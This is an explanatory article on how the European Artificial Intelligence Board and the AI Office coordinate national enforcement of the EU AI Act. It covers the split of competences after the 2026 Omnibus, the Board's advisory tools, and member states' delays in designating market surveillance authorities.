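# How the European Artificial Intelligence Board coordinates national enforcement of the AI Act

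## Who enforces the AI Act, and against whom

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in products or uses that the Act lists as risky to health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems. The European Commission, the EU's executive, estimated when it drafted the law that 85% of AI systems would fall outside the Act's requirements. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers established outside the EU as well as inside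 it.

In July 2026 the EU's legislators amended the Act with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and gave more of the supervision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems. Authorities in the 27 member states still handle most enforcement against AI systems.

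Those authorities are supposed to agree on a common approach through the European Artificial Intelligence Board. It is an advisory body under Article 65 of the Act, with one representative per member state and the AI Office as its secretariat. Jean Carberry chairs it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Board cannot inspect a company, order a system off the market or fine anyone. Those powers belong to the national authorities and the AI Office, so the Board's influence depends on how they use its advice.

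### Market surveillance

The AI Act is enforced in much the same way as EU product law. The EU has long made manufacturers of goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices responsible for ensuring that their products meet the rules, and only some products need an outside check before sale. Public authorities then police products already on the market, which is called market surveillance. The general law on market surveillance is Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the Market Surveillance Regulation. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, that regulation's references to products also cover AI systems, and its references to economic operators cover every operator under the AI Act. These operators include providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it professionally.

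Goods lawfully on sale in one member state can generally be sold in all the others, so a faulty product rarely affects only one state. If the Latvian authority orders a provider to withdraw an AI system, the order achieves little while the system stays on sale in the other 26 states. But if those states must follow the order, they are acting on a judgment they did not make, about a system they may never have examined. Much of the coordination in the Act exists because of this difficulty in product law.

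According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a market surveillance authority can investigate, monitor remotely, request corrective measures and impose penalties. Any person or company may complain to the authority if they have grounds to think someone has infringed the Act. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states when it adopts a measure.

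Under Article 74, the provider of a high-risk system must give the market surveillance authority full access to the system's documentation and to the data sets used for training, validation and testing, if necessary through a remote connection. The authority can get the source code only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and has already exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

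### The national authorities

Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, though one body may do both jobs. The law calls these national competent authorities. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires them to act independently and impartially, and requires the state to give them enough money and permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

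A notifying authority sets up and carries out the procedures for assessing, designating and monitoring conformity assessment bodies, according to the definition given alongside the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 70*. These organisations, often private, certify certain high-risk systems before sale and are called "notified bodies" once designated. Unlike a notifying authority, a market surveillance authority examines the AI systems themselves, and does so afterwards.

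There will be little certification for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and credit scoring. The AI Omnibus notes, in a recital on EUR-Lex, that the designation of certification bodies for Annex III currently concerns only biometric systems. Providers of the other Annex III systems assess their own systems. For software that sorts job applicants, the market surveillance authority may well be the first outside body to check compliance with the Act, after employers have begun to use the software.

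Member states may appoint several market surveillance authorities, but one of them must serve as the single point of contact. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur holds this role. Its page *Single Point of Contact* describes it as the central contact for the AI Office and the authorities of other member states. The public can also contact it. The role is for communication and does not put the authority in charge of the other national authorities.

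Several authorities are likely in any one state, because Article 74 hands a good deal of the work on high-risk systems to bodies that already supervise the sector:

- **Regulated products.** For AI in products under the EU laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the authority that already polices the product also polices the AI. If the product law has its own equivalent procedures for dealing with unsafe goods, those apply in place of the AI Act's.
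- **Finance.** The national financial supervisor is responsible for high-risk systems that regulated financial institutions sell or use, in so far as the system is directly connected with their financial services.
- **Law enforcement, migration and justice.** Here the state must choose its data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions under EU rules on police data. Surveillance must not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

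A state can choose an authority other than the default one for products and finance if it ensures coordination with the sectoral supervisor. For police, border and court systems, it can only choose between two kinds of independent body.

The AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, where only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply and sectoral law covers the rest. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Machinery inspectors will therefore oversee industrial robots with high-risk AI safety components under machinery law.

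The European Data Protection Supervisor, rather than any national authority, oversees how the EU's own institutions, agencies and offices comply with the AI Act. It already oversees their handling of personal data. Under the Act, it is also their market surveillance authority and can fine them, except for the Court of Justice when it acts in its judicial role.

### What the AI Office supervises

The division of enforcement between the AI Office and the member states depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model is a component that becomes an AI system when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, through the AI Office. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists what the Commission can do: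 request information, request access to a model in order to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, have a model restricted or withdrawn, and issue fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission says that it prefers technical talks with providers and will use its formal powers where talks are not enough. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began.

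The European Commission's *Article 75*, the consolidated text after the Omnibus, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems.

One group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model where the same provider developed both the model and the system, or where the two providers belong to the same undertaking (in effect, the same corporate group). The legislators carved out four exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

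- systems related to products covered by Annex I;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions themselves provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
- systems for the administration of justice.

The other group consists of systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission already designates and supervises these platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A system belongs to this group regardless of whose model it uses, and the four exceptions do not apply to it.

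The AI Office oversees OpenAI's ChatGPT because it runs on OpenAI's own models. National authorities oversee CV-sorting software if a recruitment company builds it on a model licensed from someone else, or on a small specialised model of its own. If the developer of the licensed model bought the recruitment company, oversight of the software would pass to the AI Office, even if the code stayed the same.

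The AI Office's exclusive competence covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. If an employer in Vienna uses ChatGPT at work, Austrian authorities still supervise the employer, while the AI Office supervises OpenAI for the same system.

The third exception is also badly drafted. Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, so it is hard to see how a police system could "fall under" it. The exception also covers systems that the police provide, not systems that they buy. Read literally, it leaves a company that sells police forces a tool built on its own general-purpose model under the AI Office, and the police force using the tool under the national authority.

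The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority for systems within its competence, plus more detailed powers added by the Omnibus. According to the text on EUR-Lex, its officials may enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms during an inspection, with a national judge's authorisation where national law requires it. The AI Office may accept binding commitments from a company instead of finding an infringement. It can also fine companies and add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Before it restricts or withdraws a system, it must notify the market surveillance authority of the state concerned.

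The legislators' stated reasons for centralising enforcement are coherence and the reach of these systems. The Commission also argued that it would take fewer staff. In slides for national delegates, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it estimated that it would need 53 additional full-time posts for the work, against 117 across the member states if they kept it. Those estimates were for the proposal, before the legislators settled the final scope. The Commission also argued in the slides that the AI Office does not have to meet the same independence requirements as a market surveillance authority, because it has the powers of one without being one. That may be legally correct, but it will not reassure people who worry about a political executive supervising the largest AI companies.

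### What applies when

The Act applies in stages. These are the dates that matter for enforcement, following the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended law:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Governance rules and duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for states to designate their authorities |
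| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; market surveillance under the Act; the Commission's enforcement powers over models |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

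The legislators brought the prohibitions forward to February 2025 but left the chapter on market surveillance at the general date, as ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* shows. The bans were therefore binding for eighteen months before the chapter on enforcing them applied.

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The Commission had proposed a flexible start, which it could trigger once technical standards and guidance were ready, but the legislators preferred fixed dates. The recitals' reasons for the delay include the missing standards and "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities", which the member states were responsible for setting up.

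In early December 2026, national authorities can enforce three sets of duties against the providers and deployers they supervise. The prohibitions are the most serious. The European Commission lists nine in *AI Act*, including emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The ninth, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, has applied for only a few days. To act against the seller of such a system, an authority must show that producing this material is the system's purpose, or that the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. National authorities handle cases involving a "nudification" app built on another developer's model, while the AI Office handles those involving an image generator from the model's own developer.

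Under the transparency rules, chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and providers must mark synthetic content. Since 2 December, the marking duty has also applied to providers of generative systems that were on the market before August. Finally, providers and deployers must support their staff's AI literacy, though the Omnibus has weakened this duty. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level, and it is unclear what an authority would have to prove to establish a breach.

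High-risk duties cannot yet be enforced, including those in parts of the Act that already formally apply. According to the Commission's slides in the Council of the EU document, no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so nobody is subject to the duties. For the same reason, the special access to training data and source code does not yet apply, nor does the allocation of high-risk systems to financial supervisors and data protection authorities.

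Even after the high-risk rules start to apply, they will cover a system that was already on the market only if its design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A single unit is enough for a system to count as already on the market. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its CV-sorting software in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version to private employers for years, and the authority will have no high-risk requirements to enforce against it.

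## The Board's tools for making national enforcement consistent

Each member state has one seat and one vote on the Board, regardless of size. *Article 65*, in the European Commission's consolidated text after the Omnibus, limits representatives to two three-year terms. States must choose representatives with enough power to coordinate their national authorities and collect information from them.

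A state's representative on the Board need not work for an authority that enforces the Act. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 149*, a state may send anyone from a public body who has the right powers. The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) shows that most states sent ministry officials to the Board's first meeting in September 2024, while Spain sent its AI supervision agency. The deadline for designating authorities was then almost a year away, so the mix may have changed since. Ministry officials can press for money and legislation at home, but they do not run investigations and cannot commit an independent authority to a particular position.

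The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway attend as non-voting observers. Moldova received the same status in June 2026, as Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reported.

The AI Office has no vote either, but it helps shape the meetings. Under the rules of procedure that the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted at its first meeting, the AI Office convenes the members, drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair and writes the minutes. It also proposes the terms of reference for the sub-groups and chairs them. If at least three states ask for an extra agenda item and give reasons, the AI Office should add it. Having a single secretariat saves staff and keeps information in one place. But the AI Office also enforces the Act, so states that want to discuss its enforcement depend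 on it to prepare the papers.

The members try to adopt opinions and recommendations by consensus. Any member can insist on a formal vote, which passes with the support of 14 of the 27 states. Members can also vote in writing, with at least five working days to respond, and a state that does not respond counts as having agreed. Changing the rules of procedure requires a two-thirds majority, or 18 states.

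### The chair

Under the 2024 rules, Hungary, Poland and Denmark were to chair the Board for about six months each, and the members had until 1 January 2026 to agree on a permanent way of choosing the chair. In March 2025 they created a sub-group to review the rules. Bertuzzi (2025), in the MLex article *EU AI regulators' body set for staged reform*, reported that the members might elect a chair as early as December 2025. Three weeks later, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, reported that governments had failed to agree on the changes in time and that Cyprus was likely to chair for the first half of 2026. Cyprus did so, and Ireland took over for the second half, with Jean Carberry as chair.

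The members endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026, more than ten months later than they had planned. They will now elect the chair for a two-year term, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), and the next meeting, expected in early March 2027, will follow the new rules. The announcement describes only the change to the chair, but the voting rules may have changed as well.

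An elected chair might have enough time to take a difficult subject from a first discussion to an agreed text. Five countries have held the chair in little more than two years, and none of them had long enough to do that.

### What the Board may do under Article 66

The Board must advise and assist the Commission and the member states, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 66* lists fifteen tasks that it "may" carry out to do so. Several concern national enforcement, but none produces anything binding on authorities or companies.

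The Board's first task is to help coordinate the national authorities, in practice through meetings, surveys and contact lists. For example, before the March 2025 meeting, the Commission surveyed the member states on how they planned to organise enforcement, and the AI Office then promised them a summary. An authority does not have to change its approach if such a summary shows that its neighbours do things differently.

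The Board may also support joint activities, in which several market surveillance authorities, or authorities and the Commission, look into the same kind of system or problem together. The authorities concerned must agree to this. For example, if France and Spain want to investigate emotion recognition software in call centres and Italy does not, the Board can support France and Spain but cannot require Italy to take part.

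Board members share expertise and good practice through presentations and training, and may adopt each other's methods as a result. According to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), members compared their regulatory sandboxes in March 2026. These are supervised environments where companies can develop and test AI systems. The Board may also help to assess what training national staff need. Authorities do not have to use what they learn, but small ones have good reason to, because working out how to test a recommendation system or an image generator from scratch is expensive. An authority with few specialists could save months by copying a larger one's methods.

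The Board may also help harmonise administrative practices. Article 66 lists three areas: exemptions from the usual assessment of high-risk systems, regulatory sandboxes, and tests in real-world conditions. Differences between states in these areas can distort the market, since a company might take its product to the state with the most lenient sandbox. The list is open-ended, so the Board could also address fines or complaint handling. Any text the members agree on becomes common practice only where national authorities choose to apply it.

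Opinions and recommendations are the Board's most formal product. It can issue them at the Commission's request or on its own initiative, on any matter related to the Act's implementation, including the Commission's guidelines, technical standards, reports of serious incidents, and possible changes to the prohibitions or the list of high-risk uses. Article 66 does not oblige anyone to follow a recommendation or to give reasons for ignoring it.

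The Board's view can carry weight when the Commission acts alongside it. On its page about the Board, the European Commission reports that the two bodies confirmed in July 2026 that the code of practice on AI-generated content is an adequate way to comply with the duties to mark and label such content. The code is voluntary, and an authority can still find that a company has broken the law. But every authority can now judge companies against the same code, and one that punished a company for marking its content as the code recommends would have to explain why. Of the documents the Board has endorsed, the code is probably the most useful to national enforcers today.

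### The market surveillance sub-group

Article 65(6) requires the Board to set up two standing sub-groups for the officials who will handle cases, one for market surveillance authorities and one for notifying authorities. The market surveillance sub-group also acts as the administrative cooperation group (ADCO) for the AI Act. Such groups already exist under EU product law for toys, lifts and many other goods. Under Articles 30 to 32 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, national authorities use them to run common projects and develop common methods, and the Union Product Compliance Network coordinates the groups. Under Recital 149, the Commission should support the AI group with market studies, particularly to find parts of the Act on which authorities need to coordinate urgently.

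As an ADCO, the sub-group has more freedom than the others. It reports to the Board like any sub-group, but under the 2024 rules it carries out its ADCO tasks independently and can adopt its own recommendations. The AI Office chairs it, and the members may elect a co-chair from among themselves.

This sub-group came last in the planned order, after others had started meeting. On 28 July 2025, five days before the deadline for designating authorities, the AI Office wrote to the member states to ask for nominations by 15 September. The letter, the European Commission's *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups* (2025), set the first meeting for early autumn. The AI Office asked each state to nominate one technical-level representative and a substitute from its single point of contact. It asked states that had not finished designating authorities to nominate people provisionally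 from the authorities they expected to appoint.

The provisional nominations kept slow governments from holding up the group, but some members may at first have represented bodies that had no powers under the Act. The group draws its members only from the single points of contact, so in a state with several authorities, the one responsible for, say, police systems may have to rely on another body to pass on what the group discusses.

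The sub-group existed by March 2026. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, a speech to members of the European Parliament that month, Wiewiórowski (2026), who heads the EDPS, described it as a full member. The EDPS is only an observer on the Board, but it belongs to the sub-group as a market surveillance authority.

Little else about the group is public. The Commission's page on the Board gives no date for the group's first meeting, names no co-chair and lists no document on market surveillance. The 2024 rules require the AI Office to publish the minutes of the Board's meetings, but for sub-groups they specifically require only the names of members and observers. Some secrecy is reasonable, since inspectors need to discuss companies under investigation. That reason doesn't apply to common interpretations of the Act, yet an employer who wants to know whether the authorities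 agree on what counts as emotion recognition at work has no easy way to find out.

### What the meetings have produced

The Board has met ten times since September 2024. The minutes of the third meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), cover national enforcement at some length and list representatives of every member state except Romania. The representatives compared their plans for national governance, described resource shortages and difficulty finding technical experts, and called for a more coordinated approach to penalties. The AI Office agreed to work on guidance about penalties, notifying authorities and notified bodies. Several members wanted the Commission to consult them more, and for longer, when it prepared guidance.

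The minutes attribute hardly anything to a named country, so readers cannot tell which states were short of money or experts. At the end of the meeting, one member brought up how detailed the minutes were. The others agreed only that members who wanted their position on record would have to say so when they spoke.

Penalties are a good test of the Board because the Act sets ceilings and leaves much of the rest to national law. For breaches of the transparency rules, the ceiling for larger companies is €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a chatbot fails to identify itself as AI, one national authority could fine the provider €50,000 and another €5 million, and both fines could comply with the Act. More than twenty months after the AI Office took on the work on penalties, the Commission's list of documents endorsed by the Board includes nothing on the subject.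 The list mostly covers codes of practice, technical standards and the overlap with medical device law. The AI Office may have given the states guidance privately, but companies and courts could not use it.

The Board has repeatedly discussed the setting up of national authorities. In October 2025, members discussed the challenges of implementing the Act nationally and the support they needed from the Commission, according to ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport. In June 2026, they reviewed progress in establishing market surveillance authorities. In November 2026, fifteen months after the deadline, they were still sharing their experience of appointing them.

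The Board's discussions show signs of a move towards actual enforcement. The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the September 2026 meeting covered cooperation in market surveillance, including a possible scheme to second staff from market surveillance authorities to the EDPS. The November meeting also covered prohibited practices, where national authorities already have rules to enforce. The Commission's summary of that meeting mentions no agreed position on how to enforce those rules.

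Authorities have had few cases to coordinate because market surveillance under the Act began only four months ago, so some patience is fair. But a common approach to fines will be much easier to agree on before the first large fine than after it.

### Comparison with the European Data Protection Board

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, offers a model for people who want a stronger Board. Under the GDPR, when a company handles personal data across borders, the authority in the country of its main establishment usually leads the case and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If the lead authority rejects a serious objection from one of them, the European Data Protection Board, made up of national data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, settles the dispute with a binding decision. In 2023 it ordered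 the Irish authority, which had proposed no fine, to fine Meta for sending Facebook users' data to the United States. The fine was €1.2 billion.

The European Data Protection Board can settle disagreements between national authorities over cross-border cases about personal data. The AI Board has no comparable power and can only offer an opinion when authorities disagree about the AI Act. The European Data Protection Board cannot settle those disagreements either, because it has no role in enforcing the AI Act as such, as Wiewiórowski told members of the European Parliament. Disputes over the same CV-sorting software could therefore be handled differently depending on whether they concern applicants' personal data or the AI Act.

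The argument that this is too weak rests largely on the differences between member states. In *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) writes that the Board "coordinates; it doesn't command", and that coordination is hard when national capacity is so uneven. Advice also helps least in the states that most need it, because a government that has not funded its authority can vote for a good recommendation in Brussels but lack the staff to carry it out.

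*A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) favours strengthening EU-level institutions by combining a Commission department with one or more EU agencies at arm's length from it. It also argues that when states move work from ministries to separate agencies, those agencies tend to build direct links with their EU counterparts, which makes the application of EU rules more uniform. If that is right, the sub-group of market surveillance authorities may do more for consistency than the Board itself.

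The main argument against giving the Board binding powers is that the AI Act follows product law, which leaves binding decisions to the Commission. Under the Union safeguard procedure, if a state or the Commission objects to a national measure against an AI system, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. The GDPR needs a board with binding powers because one lead authority handles a case on behalf of many others. The AI Act has no such lead authority, and the Omnibus has moved supervision of many of the systems most likely to concern all 27 states to the AI Office. Binding powers would also be odd for a Board on which ministries can hold the seats, since the Act requires the national authorities to be independent.

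That works well for disputes about measures an authority has already taken, but it does not help when an authority never opens a case, leaves a complaint unanswered for two years or sets its fines at a tenth of its neighbours' level. The Commission can sue a member state for failing to apply EU law, but such cases are slow and poorly suited to a single complaint. The main tool for these problems is advice from the Board and its sub-group. Under the 2024 rules, a recommendation on how to calculate fines would need only 14 votes and no change in the law.

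## The designation of national authorities and the missed deadline

The Board's recommendations are of little use in a state that has not designated an authority to carry them out. Article 70 of the AI Act gave every member state until 2 August 2025 to designate its market surveillance and notifying authorities and its single point of contact. That left a year for hiring and training before market surveillance under the Act began. Most states missed the deadline, and in June 2026 six still had neither type of authority.

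### What states had to send to the Commission

Besides choosing their authorities, states had to notify the Commission of their choices, make them public, and report on the authorities' funding and staff. Article 99 separately required states to notify the Commission of their national rules on penalties by the same date. A state could therefore name its authorities on time but still be late with the rules they need to impose fines.

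Just over five weeks before the deadline, Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, wrote to the member states' deputy ambassadors in Brussels. In the letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Commission, 2025), he asked for a full list of authorities, the remit of each and the law that gave it its powers. States that had not chosen the usual sectoral supervisors had to justify that choice. Viola also asked how notifying authorities would avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations they approve, and whether they had enough competent staff. States had to report on resources and assess whether they were adequate.

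Viola also asked states that would not be ready to list the steps they had completed and those that remained, give an expected adoption date, and mention anything in their "legislative, administrative or political context" that might change that date. The letter offers help with all this and contains no threat of legal action.

### How many states have designated authorities

A week before the deadline, 21 of the 27 states had not submitted a national law to implement the Act, as Pinto found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). Thirteen had not announced which authorities they would choose. Pinto studied the plans of the other 14, but two of those plans lacked government backing. A minor party had proposed Bulgaria's, and Germany's dated from before the 2025 federal election. The figure of 14 therefore counts states with publicly known plans, whether or not they had legally designated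 an authority.

The European Commission's public list covers only single points of contact. In March 2026 it included eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The number was the same in mid-April, more than eight months after the deadline, and the Commission marked three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting final national adoption. Only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had a settled contact point on the list.

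The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, tracks whether each state has designated both types of authority. This is how it sorted the states on 17 June 2026:

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both types designated (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| A proposal, an announcement or one authority (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
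| No authority designated (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Even some of the nine were late. Italy's law took effect about ten weeks after the deadline, Slovenia's in November 2025 and Finland's on 1 January 2026. Of the thirteen states that had announced nothing at the time of Pinto's review, only Hungary and Malta had designated both types of authority by June 2026. Six had made only partial designations, and five had still made none.

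The tracker does not match the Commission's list. It shows both types of authority for Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, but the list had no contact point for these countries in April. Slow notifications or slow checks by the Commission could explain this difference. Conversely, the Commission lists Latvia's consumer protection authority without reservation, while the tracker records only a ministry report suggesting it for the role.

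Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) covers 21 member states and gives an even lower count, with only four having a national AI law in force in June (Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia). Ireland still had only a proposal, even though it had already designated its authorities by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation. The bill that would set out powers and sanctions was pending. So a state in the tracker's top row may have named its authorities without yet giving them all the powers and sanctions they need.

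There does not seem to be a newer public count of designations. Germany's law took effect in July, which would bring the tracker's total to ten. Poland may have followed, since its lower house passed a bill on 11 June, but the bill still had to go through the upper house. In October, *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* (Schrepel, 2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. That figure includes bills as well as laws, so it cannot show how many authorities are ready to work. Schrepel argues that enforcement now tests the single market more than national rules do. If so, the number of working authorities is the more important figure.

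Member states also had to identify the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen, and all 27 have done so. These bodies may request documents about the high-risk systems in Annex III. Identifying them was probably easier than designating national authorities because it mostly meant listing bodies that already existed. Belgium has 20 such bodies on the Commission's list, but in June it had no market surveillance authority.

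### How states have organised enforcement

States have given the leading role to different kinds of bodies. Communications regulators are the most common choice. Cyprus, Finland, Germany, Lithuania and Slovenia have picked one as their contact point, and the Czech Republic, Portugal, Romania and Sweden have proposed or announced one as their main authority. Few states are creating new bodies. Pinto found that the early plans relied on existing institutions and tended to concentrate the notifying work while spreading market surveillance over several bodies.

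Ireland divided enforcement among 15 existing bodies, which it designated as market surveillance authorities, and made the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment the single point of contact. A new National AI Office was due to take over as coordinator and contact point by 2 August 2026. An Irish company in a regulated sector can deal with a supervisor it already knows, but all 15 bodies have to learn the same law, and the new office will have to keep their enforcement consistent.

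**Italy** has a simpler structure. Its National Cybersecurity Agency is both the market surveillance authority and the contact point, and the Agency for Digital Italy is the notifying authority. The cybersecurity agency should find it easier than most authorities to hire people who can analyse software. It is less clear whether it has the expertise in fundamental rights that Article 70 also requires, for example to spot discrimination in recruitment.

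Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, a year before the Act entered into force. But in April 2026 the Commission still listed the agency's role as awaiting final adoption, and in June the law that would name a notifying authority was still a draft. Other Spanish authorities will supervise their own sectors alongside the agency.

France plans to extend the powers of its existing authorities, with the Directorate-General for Competition, Consumer Affairs and Fraud Control as coordinator and contact point. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, France does not intend to adapt its other laws to the AI Act, but it needs a law to assign the enforcement powers. In June 2026, that law was still a proposal.

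**Germany** missed the August 2025 deadline by almost a year. The government acknowledged the deadline in its bill, which it sent to the upper house as a particularly urgent measure (Bundestag, 2026). The lower house adopted the bill on 11 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's entry for Germany still listed it as awaiting that vote, so the entry was out of date on the day it was updated. The law took effect on 29 July, four days before market surveillance under the Act began.

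Under that law, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for telecoms and other networks, supervises any area that no other authority covers. Existing supervisors remain responsible for finance, vehicles and other regulated products, and the media authorities of the federal states for the media sector. The Bundesnetzagentur also receives complaints about breaches of the Act from anywhere in Germany and passes them to the right authority (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). A new centre inside the regulator helps the other authorities with difficult decisions and promotes consistent interpretation of the law.

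Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) points out that nobody can settle a disagreement between these authorities with a binding decision. The Board also lacks this power at EU level. If the financial supervisor and the Bundesnetzagentur read a rule differently, the German representative may struggle to state Germany's position to the Board. Courts could eventually decide, but only in cases that reach them.

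The German law also rules out fines against public bodies. Under the AI Act, states decide "to what extent" such fines are possible, and Simmons & Simmons argue that this wording may not allow a state to exclude them altogether. If Germany's reading stands, German public bodies will not be fined for breaches of the Act that could lead to fines in a neighbouring state.

Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 70 requires national authorities to be completely independent, as data protection authorities must be, or allows a lesser degree of independence. Germany has promised complete independence only to the new Bundesnetzagentur chamber that handles sensitive high-risk systems, such as those for law enforcement and border management. Ireland and Hungary have given central roles to government ministers. If courts adopt the stricter standard, both countries would need to reconsider those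 roles, because a minister could hardly meet it.

### Denmark's partial start

Denmark has a reputation as one of the first states to act. Its Law No. 467 took effect on the day of the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute. The law made the Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the coordinating market surveillance authority and the contact point. It also gave market surveillance roles to the data protection authority and the Court Administration.

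A year later, the Danish ministry responsible for digital policy told journalists that it was still working on designating supervisory authorities. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that the previous government's bill to set up Danish supervision had lapsed because of the March 2026 election. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year.

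Both accounts can be right if the 2025 law covers only part of the AI Act. The news report is about the transparency rules, which had started to apply a few days earlier. When the 2025 law took effect, the prohibitions were the main rules that already bound companies and that national authorities would later have to enforce. The most likely explanation is that Denmark has named authorities for the prohibitions but, in August 2026, had none for chatbots that pose as people or for unlabelled deepfakes. The bill may have returned to parliament since then. Either way, Denmark falls between the tracker's first two rows.

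### Why so many states were late

Elections are the best-documented cause of delay. An election stopped the Danish bill outright. In Germany, a draft existed before the 2025 election, but the new cabinet did not adopt its own version until February 2026.

Ordinary lawmaking also takes time. Luxembourg introduced its bill in December 2024, well before the deadline, and it was still a draft 18 months later. The Netherlands, which had to coordinate ten sectoral authorities, published draft legislation only in April 2026. Romania's parliament had a bill in 2025, but most of the official opinions on it were negative, partly because it did not take account of the AI Act. The government started again with a memorandum in March 2026.

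The evidence that complicated structures caused the delays is weak. Finland and Ireland chose decentralised models and are among the nine, while Austria and Estonia are small and had designated nobody. The legal route may matter more. Ireland used a statutory instrument and Hungary a government decree, so neither had to wait for parliament to pass a new act before naming its authorities.

There is little public information about why the states furthest behind are late. Austria has had an AI Service Desk since before the deadline, and a 2023 policy package indicated that the desk would eventually become a market surveillance authority. Belgium's coalition agreement points to the telecoms regulator. Both governments seem to have known roughly which bodies they wanted, so money or a dispute between ministries may be delaying them. Pinto notes that some of the discussions about designation take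 place in confidential meetings between ministries.

### What happens without an authority

During the first year, the delay mainly reduced preparation time, because national authorities could not yet enforce the Act. Enforcement could begin on 2 August 2026, but some states still had no one to carry it out.

People who want to complain notice this first. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a citizen who discovers an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain about it. The AI Office can take up only cases within its own competence. The employer in Vienna who uses ChatGPT at work, for instance, answers to a national authority that Austria had not designated as of June. If that employer used emotion recognition on its staff, the ban would apply, but the employees would have no market surveillance authority to turn to.

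The delay also hurts companies, although some welcome the lack of enforcement. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry complained that businesses cannot postpone compliance until the "coming parliamentary year". Without a national authority, they have nobody in their own country to ask what the rules mean, so a careful company may spend money on precautions it does not need. Meanwhile, a competitor that takes no precautions runs little risk of being penalised.

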